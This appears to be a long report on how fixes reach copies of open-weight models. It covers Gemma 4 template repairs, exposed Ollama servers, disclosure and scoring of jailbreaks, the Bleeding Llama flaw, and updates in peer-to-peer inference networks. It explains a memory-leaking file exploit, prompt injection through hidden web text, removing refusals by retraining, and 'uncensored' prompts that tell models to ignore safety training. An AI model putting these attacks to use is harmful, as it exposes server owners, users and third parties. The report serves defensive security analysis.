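Google's summary of the repair on Hugging Face lists several bugs. For instance, the template could lose the model's earlier reasoning during a chain of tool calls, and it could turn a badly formatted tool call into nonsense without reporting an error. The corrected version reached the page of the E4B model, one of the smaller sizes, on July 15. The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* describes what appears to be the same update and notes that Google updated every size but kept the name "Gemma 4". Some users objected and wanted a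 new name, such as "Gemma 4.1". Keeping the name lets programs that load the model by name get the correction at their next start instead of staying on the old version, but everyone else is less likely to notice that there is an update to download.

Unsloth also publishes quantized copies of Gemma 4. Its maintainer, danielhanchen (2026), added Google's new template to the E4B copy on July 17, two days after Google's commit. The 31B copy got the same change on July 18 and the 12B copy on July 24. So a diligent publisher took two to nine days and had to update each size separately. Other publishers have to do this too. In *Update chat_template.jinja*, bdellabe of Red Hat AI proposed a nine-line change to the template in the company's quantized copy of the 26B model.

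The correction still had to get from those pages to people's machines. A reply in the forum thread *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request* warns that updating the program that runs the model may not be enough, because an older quantized file still contains the old template. Users have to download the file again or override its template. XMB480, the publisher of a repaired Qwen model, similarly explains in *Qwen 27B* that programs for GGUF files use the embedded template by default, so users must name the corrected one in the command that starts the program.

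Some users' models didn't receive the template that was in their file. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user investigated why a quantized Gemma 4 model behaved oddly in Ollama, which downloads the template separately from the weights. The weights file contained the full template, but Hugging Face's connection to Ollama had supplied a generic 159-byte one in its place. A publisher could therefore add Google's correction to the file without changing the template this user's model received. The copy from Ollama's own library didn't have the problem, because Ollama has special code for Gemma 4. vLLM's guide recommends another Gemma 4 template, which comes with vLLM, and a user in *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?* found that it left out the model's reasoning during tool calls.

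It was also unclear whether Google's repair was right. ManniX-ITA, who publishes a modified Gemma 4, reported in *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use* that the template fed the model its own earlier reasoning, which could cause endless repetition. The same code was in Google's models and every third-party quantized copy in the audit. In tests on the modified model, the original template failed in 9 of 24 runs and Google's proposed repair in 7 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. With the earlier reasoning removed, none of the 24 runs failed. But another user, in *fix: chat_template, keep tool-call reasoning across later user turns*, complained that Google's July 15 version removed too much of that reasoning and asked for more of it to be kept. Publishers of derivatives had to choose one of these versions or write their own.

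Corrections can also start with the people who make the copies. In January 2025, Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth found bugs in the files Microsoft released with its Phi-4 model. The bugs explained stray symbols that Willison had noticed in the model's answers (*Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*). The Hans published repaired quantized copies, so anyone who downloaded those got a better version than Microsoft's original.

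We can tell when the Gemma 4 correction appeared on Google's page and on Unsloth's, but nobody has published a count of the machines that installed it.

### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

Outsiders can see some of the machines that run open-weight models. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for computers running Ollama, a program for running these models. Ollama normally answers only requests from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries over 293 days.

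About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all sightings. Another 36% appeared only once. Internet providers often reassign IP addresses, so some of these may be home computers already counted under another address. The total therefore probably overstates the number of machines.

The hosts were on 4,032 networks. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, 32% were on the networks of large cloud companies and 32% were on telecom or residential networks. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 30% of the hosts were in China and just over 20% in the United States.

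SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% or 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, and it describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. These figures roughly indicate how many owners cannot be contacted. For a home computer on a well-known network, an outsider can identify the internet provider but usually not the customer, so a notice about a fix would have to go through the provider.

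The models on these machines varied much less than the machines' locations. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted sightings, hosts or days. One compression format, Q4_K_M, which stores most weights in about 4 bits each, was on 48% of hosts. Overall, 4-bit formats made up 72% of those observed, and 16-bit formats 19%. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Most hosts had only a few models, but 1.46% had 20 or more.

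Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, 22% could process images, and 26% had models that reason before answering. About 5,000 capable hosts were available 87% of the time on average. At least 201 hosts used a standard "uncensored" system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training. SentinelLABS could count only exposed prompts, so the true number is probably higher.

SentinelLABS concludes that "distribution is decentralized, but dependency is centralized". The scan clearly supports the claim about distribution. No company or country could update or switch off most of these hosts, although a few large cloud providers could reach about a third of them.

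Meta, Alibaba and Google made the models at the root of the leading families, so a flaw in one of those models could affect many hosts, and a fix from its developer would be useful to many owners. But a host that has downloaded Llama can keep running it without Meta, even if Meta publishes a correction or stops making models. Each family name also covers many different files, and a single Gemma 4 model has 53 versions. Two models that share a format, such as Q4_K_M, can both be affected by a fault in how the serving software reads that format, which is a software fault like the flaws in Ollama's own code. But the two models have different weights, so one may refuse a harmful request that the other answers.

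Most hosts in the scan run 4-bit files, so corrected full-precision weights are of little direct use to their owners. This suggests that a developer would do better to publish corrected quantized copies alongside the full-precision weights, or to give the main publishers of quantized copies advance notice.

The scan found only hosts whose owners had changed Ollama's default setting, by mistake or on purpose, and left the machine open to strangers. It missed private computers, company servers behind firewalls and machines running other software, so its results don't represent everyone who runs an open-weight model. The owners of exposed hosts might well be slower than average to install a fix, but the scan didn't measure that.

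### Estimating uptake

Uptake depends on how many copies are in each group of users and on what happens in each group:

U = Σ s × r × i

For each group, s is its share of all running copies, r is the chance that the fix reaches a copy in a form its owner can use, and i is the chance that the owner then installs it. The groups must not overlap, so a copy that is both pinned and quantized counts in only one. The numbers in this example are invented.

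| Group | Share of copies (s) | Fix reaches them (r) | They install it (i) | Adds to uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic followers | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Pinned users | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Quantized copies | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tunes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.312 |

About 31% of copies get the fix, and most of those belong to the fifth of users who follow the developer automatically. If the developer released corrected quantized copies along with the corrected weights and got the main publishers to do the same, the reach among quantized copies would rise from 0.3 to 0.9. That group would then contribute 18 percentage points instead of 6, raising total uptake to about 43%. The same improvement among fine-tunes, from 0.2 to 0.8, would add less than one percentage point, because there are few of them and their owners rarely install fixes.

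In the example, raising uptake well past half requires both better distribution and more owners willing to install the fix. If the fix reached every copy but owners were no more willing to install it, uptake would be 52%. If every owner who received the fix installed it but it reached no more copies, uptake would be 49%.

For derivatives, r is a product of probabilities, because each maker in the chain has to pass the fix on. If each has an even chance of doing so, a copy four steps from the original has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of getting the fix. This is a reason to offer the fix as a separate file that works on many derivatives, like Han and Takahashi's adapter. Users could then get it directly, without waiting for each maker to pass it on.

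The formula weights every copy equally, but a server that answers thousands of people matters more than a laptop someone opens once a month. If a developer could find out each group's share of all requests, it could use that as s instead. It would also need to distinguish owners who haven't heard of a fix from those who don't want it. For the 201 hosts with "uncensored" prompts, i is probably close to zero however well the developer distributes a refusal update.

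## How patches spread in open-source software, compared with model weights

Anyone can download, change and run open-source software or an open-weight model, and the developers cannot repair the copies on other people's computers. Over several decades, open-source programmers have worked out a routine for getting fixes to the people who run those copies. The routine does not rely on forcing anyone to install a fix, so the developers of open-weight models could in principle copy it.

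The table compares its usual steps with what exists for a flaw in a model's weights, such as a failure to refuse dangerous requests.

| Step | In open-source software | For a flaw in model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder writes to the developer's security address | Some developers take reports, but many don't accept jailbreaks |
| Embargo | Both sides keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready | Possible, but less useful |
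| Identifier | An authorized organization assigns a CVE number | Unsettled for model behavior |
| Severity score | The CVSS scale, from 0 to 10 | A draft scale for jailbreaks |
| Fixed release | A new version, often with only a few changed lines | New weights, an adapter or a new template |
| Advisory | A notice listing the affected and corrected versions | No standard form |
| Update request | Tools compare installed versions with CVE records and propose an update | No general equivalent |
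| Installation | Automatic, or by the owner | By the owner, unless a program loads the model by name |

Serving software such as Ollama is ordinary software, so its faults belong in the middle column.

### Where a report goes

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. Four belong to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and accept reports only about that company's systems. The other eight belong to security agencies, incident databases and similar organizations, and accept reports about any AI system. A researcher who finds a flaw in a stranger's fine-tune of Llama can therefore report it to one of these eight, but the recipient can only record the flaw or pass it on.

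Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The person who finds the flaw then has to fill in a separate form for each company, and the forms range from seven fields to 53. Many of the AI researchers the team consulted did not know which reporting channels existed.

Some developers also don't want reports about ways to bypass a model's refusals. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' disclosure policies and found 11 mentions of jailbreaking, but only three vendors treated it as an eligible vulnerability. Vendors treated data poisoning and attacks that copy a model or extract information from it as eligible in more than 80% of mentions. Those attacks resemble familiar security problems, in which an outsider damages or steals something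 that belongs to the company.

Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form for reporting flaws, with six required fields. Early on, the person reporting the flaw answers whether it has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and then sees only the questions that apply. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once, in a format the recipients' computers can sort. Once they name a model, the system adds the relevant recipients automatically.

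This would help with a flaw that Llama and Gemma share. It would help less with derivative models, because Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work. They also have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

A flaw report about an open-weight model can improve the next version without changing the current one. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a public trial of flaw reporting for OLMo, a model whose developer publishes its weights and training data. During the trial, the organizers changed OLMo's documentation to rule out legal advice as an intended use. They expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard, a safety filter.

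### Why an embargo protects fewer people

In software, whoever finds a flaw usually agrees to keep it private for a limited time, often 90 days, while the developer prepares a fix. Publishing the flaw then gives people who run the software a reason to install the fix. Attackers also learn what to look for, but they have fewer targets as more people update.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) argues that the case for keeping a flaw secret while a fix is developed is weaker when nobody can patch it, because the secrecy is valuable mainly as an incentive to produce an effective fix. With open weights, attackers can still exploit some flaws after a fix exists. Suppose that 99% of owners install the fix. If the flaw lets attackers break into servers, they lose 99% of their targets. But if the flaw is a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, an attacker needs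 only one unpatched copy and can keep using their own indefinitely.

Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model therefore has a harder decision about whether to disclose it. Publishing the prompt that triggers the flaw lets anyone who has the old weights use it permanently. Staying silent leaves companies that use the model unaware, and someone else may find the same prompt anyway. *To Err is AI* notes that disclosure gives users and companies information they need, but also gives bad actors a guide to flaws they can exploit before anyone has adequately patched them.

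One compromise is to publish a list of the affected versions and a filter that catches the attack, but withhold the attack prompt. Operators who want protection can install the filter. Attackers can study it for hints, so this works best when the filter covers a whole category of requests rather than one distinctive phrase.

The decision is easier when the flaw harms the person running the model. If hidden text on a web page can make an AI shopping assistant buy the wrong product, the person running it wants the fix, and an embargo works much as it does for software.

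### Numbering and scoring a flaw

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number lets different organizations confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Authorized organizations assign the numbers and publish the records under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*. Security scanners use these records to warn owners about outdated software, so a flaw without a number can go unnoticed even after the developer has fixed it.

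It is unclear whether a model's failure to refuse a dangerous request qualifies for a CVE number. The CVE program has defined a vulnerability as a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component, which might include a weights file. But OpenAI, which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, limits its policy to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). A model that gives a user dangerous instructions doesn't obviously compromise any of these. NVIDIA similarly considers a model to be behaving as expected when an attack recovers its training data, and puts the remedy in the surrounding system.

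Researchers have considered assigning vulnerability numbers to models themselves. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) points out that, like a program, a trained model has a defined version, can stay in use for a long time and can be vulnerable. It leaves open whether the number would be more useful on the training data or on the software used to build the model. The choice particularly affects derivatives, because a number attached to one weights file would not lead a scanner to the 53 quantized copies of a Gemma 4 model, which are all different files.

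In July 2026, a conference on AI and the CVE system ended without a clear consensus on broader changes to the program. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants worried about the growing number of reports. They wanted the organizations that depend on open-source software to give its maintainers more money, expertise, patches and tools.

After assigning a software flaw an identification number, security specialists usually score its severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). There is no accepted equivalent for jailbreaks. After suspending Fable 5 in response to the government's export controls, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria and began developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

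| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak makes even experts much faster |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely available online |

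The Fable 5 technique that Amazon's researchers reported would score low on capability gain because the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit. A score like this might have made the argument between Anthropic and the government in June more specific.

The scale is less informative for open weights. Someone who holds the weights can train most refusals away with public methods, and the modified model then answers many kinds of harmful request on the first attempt. Almost any open-weight model would therefore score high on breadth and discoverability, and also on ease of weaponization once one person had published a modified copy. Only capability gain would still separate one model from another, and the developer can estimate it before releasing the weights.

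Anthropic also proposes matching its response to the score. For the most severe jailbreaks, it would begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. The developer of an open-weight model could use the same scale to decide how urgently to warn people, but it has no servers where it could deploy the protections for everyone.

### Bleeding Llama

In 2026, a serious flaw in Ollama showed that the usual patching process can fail even when the developer fixes the code quickly. Researchers at the security company Cyera found that a stranger could read an Ollama server's memory, and they named the flaw Bleeding Llama.

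*Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) explains the attack. A GGUF file lists how many numbers each of its tables contains, and Ollama used this count without checking it. An attacker could upload a file that listed a million numbers but held only a few bytes. When the attacker had Ollama convert the file from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the program read past the end of the data into its own memory and wrote what was there into a new model. This conversion loses no information, so the stolen data survived intact. The attacker then had Ollama upload the new model to a server they controlled.

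These three requests required no password. The stolen memory could include other users' conversations and the secret keys that give programs access to paid services. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS.

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on February 2. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fix, version 0.17.1, to February 25, though Hartmann dates the release one day earlier. Either way, Ollama took about three weeks, which is a good response time. But the release notes, reproduced in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, did not mention a security fix. They listed support for another model architecture, better use of memory, and web search. Owners who didn't need these changes had no obvious reason to update.

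The flaw's CVE identifier was also late. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* reports that MITRE, which manages the CVE system, did not respond for two months to a request for one. Another numbering authority, Echo, assigned it in late April. The CVE Program (2026) published the record on May 4, 68 days after the fix. Until then, scanners that depended on CVE records could not flag the flaw. Ollama's code is public, so an attacker could have found the flaw during that time by comparing the versions before and after the fix.

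On May 5, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reported that strangers could reach about 300,000 Ollama servers over the internet. Some of the owners had probably installed the fix, version 0.17.1, by then, so the number of vulnerable servers was probably lower, though news reports often gave it as 300,000.

Ollama's Windows version had a different problem, in its updater. The updater was supposed to check that each update carried a valid digital signature, but the check approved every file, according to CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team. A second flaw let the update server's reply determine where the updater saved the file. An attacker who could tamper with that reply could put a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login. This is harder than attacking an exposed server, because the attacker first has to control the update server, the victim's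 connection or some setting on the victim's computer.

The security company Striga reported both flaws to Ollama in January. Its co-founder told Help Net Security that nobody replied from the official security address, and that one maintainer acknowledged the report but then stopped responding (*Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*). CERT Polska took over after five weeks and published the flaws on April 29, before Ollama had a fix. Publishing is the usual last resort when a developer doesn't respond, and it may have prompted the fix that a maintainer added to Ollama's code twelve days later.

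Version 0.23.3 delivered the fix, which its release notes list only as "app: harden update flows". Before then, Striga had advised owners to turn off automatic updates. Owners who did so had to install the fix themselves or turn updates back on, while the others received it through the faulty updater.

Even with this faulty updater, Ollama could distribute software more easily than models. The release notes for version 0.17.5 describe a fix for Qwen 3.5 models that kept repeating themselves and warn that users may have to download the models again in addition to updating the program.

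Some changes to a model's behavior can spread through software updates, though. Ollama 0.20.6 included Google's latest corrections for tool calling in Gemma 4, because Ollama has its own code for preparing that model's prompts. An Ollama update could also give everyone who installs it a safety instruction or filter without new weights, but owners could still remove it.

### How many owners install a patch

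Nobody has published a reliable count of the servers that are still vulnerable to Bleeding Llama. The closest is an undated table in Bitsight's *CVE-2026-7482 Details*, which lists 1,233 observations in the United States and gives their share as 32.92%, implying about 3,700 worldwide. The gap between that figure and Cyera's 300,000 servers doesn't show that nearly all of them received the fix, because Bitsight doesn't explain what counts as an observation and the two companies may have searched in very different ways. The security company Malware Patrol found only about 14,000 exposed Ollama servers in an earlier scan, while SentinelLABS and Censys counted 175,108 over 293 days.

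Malware Patrol also checked which versions were running on a sample of 4,400 servers. Only about 7% had the latest stable release, and nearly 38% ran one of four old releases from the 0.5 series. These owners were clearly not installing every update, though an old version isn't necessarily dangerous.

An automatic request doesn't guarantee an update either. Many programmers use tools that detect when a project depends on outdated software and propose an update for a person to approve. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, one such proposal in a US military code repository, would move the project from Ollama 0.12.11 straight to 0.24.0. So the project was still using a version with the Bleeding Llama flaw after the CVE record and the news coverage, though its servers may never have been open to strangers.

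Heartbleed is a useful comparison because it was much better publicized. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and it also let strangers read a server's memory. The fix, the CVE number and the announcement all appeared on April 7, 2014, and the story was news around the world. Live in the Future's *300,000 AI Servers Had Heartbleed's Exact Architecture. Nobody Noticed for Three Months* cites estimates of 500,000 to 600,000 vulnerable servers at the time and 199,500 in January 2017. The estimates used different methods, but they suggest that at least a third as many servers were still vulnerable after almost three years, even though the fix was free and the flaw endangered the owners' own data.

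Sometimes there is no fix to install. In July 2026, the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* described a flaw that lets a stranger crash an Ollama server. The group had reported the flaw in May 2025 and published it as a "zero-day", its label for a flaw the developer has not patched.

Even software with good tools, clear warnings and motivated owners doesn't reach 100% patch uptake, so a realistic goal for model weights is well below that.

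### Four differences between software and models

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue that even a perfect copy of the routine for patching software would work less well for models. They consider language models whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. They find four differences from open-source software.

The most obvious difference is that models are harder to patch. A typical software patch changes a few lines of code. Zingg and colleagues consider light retraining unreliable because it sometimes hides a flaw without removing it. They conclude that a developer could be certain the flaw was gone only by training a new model from scratch, and even that would not guarantee safe answers to every request. Most people don't demand such certainty of software, where a patch can also be incomplete. Easy fixes like Arif and colleagues'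 prefix can still make a model much safer in ordinary use.

Patches to model weights are also harder to review than software patches. A programmer can read a software patch and see what it does. The same is true of a change to a chat template, and anyone could have checked the nine lines that a Red Hat AI employee proposed for Gemma 4. But a patch to the weights may change billions of numbers, and no reviewer can tell from reading them whether it adds a refusal or a hidden weakness. Owners have to test the patch or trust whoever made it.

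Reproducing a model is harder still. Users can build many open-source programs from the published code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the developer's version. Training the same model twice on the same data normally produces different weights, and few organizations could afford the second run. Someone who downloads a corrected model therefore can't confirm that it came from the corrected training data. Zingg and colleagues discuss attested training, in which secure hardware signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Researchers have so far demonstrated it only on small models and for fine-tuning.

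The last difference is who gets hurt. A software flaw usually affects whoever runs the software, so that person has a reason to install the patch. A jailbreak can harm people who have never used the model, while the person running it may want the flaw to stay. Better tools might reduce the first three problems, but they would not change whether that person wants the flaw fixed.

### Who has a reason to patch

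An owner who thinks only about their own interests will install a fix if

pL > c

where p is the chance that someone exploits the flaw, L is what the owner would lose, and c is the cost of installing the fix, including any useful answers the model stops giving. If H is the harm to everyone else, the fix is worth installing for society as a whole when

p(L + H) > c

The two conditions differ most when L is small and H is large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bleeding Llama has a 5% chance of costing a small company $100,000. The company's expected loss is $5,000, so an hour spent updating Ollama is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose the company's model would help strangers commit fraud. The expected harm to the victims is $10,000, but the company expects to lose only $10. If a refusal update would cost it $500 in blocked legitimate work, the company saves money by leaving the flaw in place.

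*PatchBench* and other tests measured over-refusal, which shows that a safety patch can make a model less useful. Someone who runs a patched model for harmless work may get a worse product and little personal benefit. Someone who wants the harmful answers would not want even a perfect update, because it would remove them.

But some software flaws also harm mostly outsiders. Criminals use hijacked computers to attack other people, for example, and the owners may barely notice. And many flaws in models harm the operator, as the table shows.

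| Flaw | Who is likely to be harmed | Does the operator want the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger can read the server's memory | The operator and its users | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page takes over an AI agent | The agent's user | Yes |
| A company's chatbot insults customers | The customers, and the company's reputation | Usually |
| A model on a private computer helps its owner commit a crime | Other people | No |

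Zingg and colleagues limit their argument similarly, with jailbreaks as the example. The term that changes in the uptake formula is i, the chance that an owner who receives a fix installs it. A developer can reasonably expect owners to cooperate with fixes for the first three flaws in the table. For the fourth, better notices and automatic updates would mostly reach people who weren't causing the harm.

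Zingg and colleagues argue that harmless users do nothing to reduce the danger to the public when they install a fix for a jailbreak. This is right for a model that runs on an ordinary laptop, because a criminal can download a copy, but it is too strong where attackers depend on other people's machines. A very large model needs expensive hardware, and a criminal without it might use a public chatbot or one of the exposed Ollama servers. If the owners of those systems add refusals or close them to strangers, the criminal has fewer machines to use.

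Software developers can also show intrusive warnings to owners who are reluctant to update, or stop an old version from running. Serving software could do some of this for models. Ollama's app already shows a notice when a model is out of date, although a bug made it appear wrongly until version 0.19.0. Someone determined to keep the old weights could ignore the notice or use another program.

### Letting anyone find and repair flaws

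Defenders of openness reasonably reply that when anyone can examine a model, many more people can find its flaws and repair them without the developer's permission. Unsloth's Phi-4 repairs and Han and Takahashi's adapter are examples. By contrast, Amazon's researchers could only report what they had found in Fable 5 and wait for Anthropic to act.

Open weights also let users keep an old version of a model if the developer's new safety measures block their work. This matters to people like Moussouris, who want to use models to defend software.

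Zingg and colleagues credit research on open-weight models with much of what is known about attacks on language models, and they note that public training code can help reviewers find malicious instructions. But they think attackers currently benefit more than defenders. Finding a jailbreak depends largely on having enough computing power. An attacker can use it immediately, while a defender still has to build a fix and persuade other people to install it.

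Their evidence from software also suggests that public code is not necessarily safer. One study they cite found no significant difference between open- and closed-source software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. People have to look for flaws, and someone has to read their reports. Ollama's code was public throughout the months when Striga got no answer about the updater.

How much openness helps depends on the flaw. If the flaw harms the people who run the model, openness is a clear advantage, because any competent person can publish a repair and users have reason to want it. If the flaw lets people misuse the model, the flawed copy stays available alongside the repaired one. Research on the flaw can still be useful, because attacks found on open weights often work on hosted models too, and the operator of a hosted model can install the fix for everyone who uses it.

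## Changing the model in a peer-to-peer inference network

An owner who installs a fix on one machine in a peer-to-peer inference network may change only part of the calculation. Whether the fix works depends on what the other owners install, and the network may wrongly flag the corrected machine as cheating.

### How Petals answers a request

Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) is a well-documented early design, built to let people with ordinary graphics cards jointly run models too large for any one of them to run alone. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, takes up 352 GB at 16-bit precision. Holding it would take 44 graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each, or 22 after compression to 8 bits.

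A language model processes text in a fixed sequence of layers, and each Petals node holds several consecutive ones. The user runs a program called the client, which keeps the small part of the model that converts text into vectors and back. A request goes through five steps:

1. Each node announces which layers it holds in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants' machines maintain together.
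2. The client measures how quickly nearby nodes respond and picks a chain of nodes that covers every layer.
3. It turns the request into vectors and sends them to the first node in the chain.
4. Each node runs its layers and passes the result on.
5. From the last result, the client calculates the probabilities for the next token, picks one and sends it through the chain again.

In a test with 14 machines in Europe and North America, BLOOM produced a little under one token per second.

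Petals is designed to handle nodes that disappear without warning. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes a client that saves everything it sends to each node. If a node stops responding, the client bans it, finds another with the same layers and sends the saved data there. Nodes also check periodically for layers with too few hosts and switch to those layers if they find any. Because the service keeps running when someone unplugs a computer, it is hard for one owner to stop a flawed model.

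The 2022 paper briefly discusses updating the main model. Nodes would announce which versions they support and clients would request the one they want, so a new version would be another group of layers. Borzunov and colleagues thought this would be straightforward to add but left it as future work. They expected newer layers to replace older ones naturally. That seems likely for an update that makes the model more capable, but less likely for one that makes it refuse more requests, because a user who preferred the flawed version could keep requesting it as long as enough nodes served it.

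### Who chooses the version

Newer systems give some parties more control. *Parallax* (2025) reports tests on real volunteer machines with models of up to tens of billions of parameters, and criticizes Petals for not scheduling requests globally. A network-wide scheduler could speed up answers and also send requests only to nodes with corrected weights. Whoever set its rules would then have much of an operator's power over which version of the model answers requests.

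BeeNet, which was live in October 2026, has an operator. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, describe it as an early example of their design, the Open Inference Market. It is meant for models small enough to fit on one graphics card, so each machine runs a whole model. The operator admits the machines, gives them jobs and audits their work, so it could enforce a fix by sending jobs only to updated machines. Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 32 requests, and it answered all of them. But every response carried the same hardware label, so the test is weak evidence about machines that independent owners run.

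Lin and Zhang want to hand the operator's powers to the participants one at a time: owning the computers, keeping the records, judging the work and releasing the payments. They do not list the power to decide when a model version is too dangerous to serve. In their design, the requester specifies a model, and a gateway writes a digest of that model's weights into each job. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change.

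The most detailed treatment of this decision is in *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a working document at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It describes ODSI, a system that needs no single administrator and divides an operator's work among several roles. Some participants store the weights, some run layers, and others help clients find nodes, choose the chain, check results, settle disputes or record who contributed.

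| | Petals | BeeNet | ODSI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model version | Node owners decide what to host, and clients choose from that | The operator can, through its choice of machines | Whoever the network's written rules name |
| Who publishes the client program | The Petals developers, with public source code | The operator provides the service's interface | Anyone who follows the shared specifications |
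| Who runs the way in | The participants, through the shared directory | The operator | Discovery nodes, which may have many owners |

Even with a shared directory, a newcomer has to know the address of at least one machine already in the network. Whoever publishes the default addresses can therefore influence which network newcomers join.

Each ODSI model version has a signed manifest that lists the digest of every file the version needs. The manifest also identifies any safety components, such as a filter, so a network could require its nodes to run the filter as part of the version. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sharing out the computing "does not determine who can publish a model version", change its safety policy or repair a vulnerability. Each network has to write its own rules for this, including for withdrawing a version and for emergency suspension.

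The draft also tells clients to request an explicit version instead of "latest". This prevents mismatched layers, but users of the network don't get fixes automatically, unlike people who load Gemma 4 by name from Hugging Face. News that a version has been withdrawn can also reach some parts of the network late, so the draft advises clients to consider how recent their information is before they accept a chain of nodes.

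### Four nodes and one correction

Suppose that four nodes, A, B, C and D, each hold a quarter of a model's layers. If a, b, c and d are the calculations they perform, a request x produces

y = d(c(b(a(x))))

Now B installs corrected weights, b′, and the others do not. The result becomes

y′ = d(c(b′(a(x))))

If the correction changes only B's layers, y′ is the fully corrected model's output, and B has fixed the model for everyone who uses this chain. If the correction changes layers throughout the model, users get output from an untested mix of corrected and uncorrected layers.

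A simplified example shows why the hybrid may not help. In most language models, each layer adds something to a running total that the next layer receives. In this example, one number in that total measures how dangerous the request seems, and the model refuses at 0.9 or above. For one dangerous request, each old quarter of the model adds 0.1 and each corrected quarter adds 0.3. The old model reaches 0.4 and answers, and with only B corrected it reaches 0.6 and still answers. It doesn't refuse until three of the four nodes have updated, which brings the total to 1.0.

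A real layer's output also depends on what earlier layers produce, so B's fix could have a larger or smaller effect than this. The hybrid would probably still work after a small edit, such as Han and Takahashi's adapter, because it preserves most of each layer's output. Full retraining is riskier, since C and D would receive vectors unlike those their old weights were trained to process. If the new model used vectors of a different length, the chain would not run at all.

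B also has to time the change. While a model writes an answer, each node keeps intermediate results from the earlier tokens. If B changes its weights partway through, the stored results no longer match those computed with the new weights, so B should finish the answer first or have the client start again.

A larger network would have several nodes for each quarter. If a share u of them have updated and clients ignore versions, a request has a u⁴ chance of passing only through corrected layers. With half of the nodes updated, about 6% of requests get the complete fix, and about 88% go through a mixture of old and new layers. With 90% updated, only 66% get the complete fix. The share of updated nodes can therefore greatly overstate how well users are protected.

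Version labels would solve much of this problem, because a client that wanted the fix could choose only corrected nodes. It would need one for each quarter of the model.

### Checking a node against the old weights

Networks that pay node owners need to check their work, because an owner could save money by secretly running a smaller model. The usual method is to run the agreed model on the finished text and compare the results. This is much faster than writing the text, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' machines, reports that checking can be up to 100 times as fast as writing the text.

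INTELLECT-2 used a check called TOPLOC. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the node records the 128 largest values in the model's final internal state once every 32 tokens. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the detailed digits. The node fails the check if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ from the checker's, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

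Some difference is normal because graphics cards round numbers differently. At most 28 exponents differed across honest runs with various cards and settings, compared with at least 125 when the node used a different model.

A newer pair of methods is more sensitive. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, start from the fact that a model picks each token partly at random. If the node and the checker use the same random numbers, honest copies pick the same token more than 98% of the time. When they disagree, Token-DiFR calculates

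δ = z(v) − z(c)

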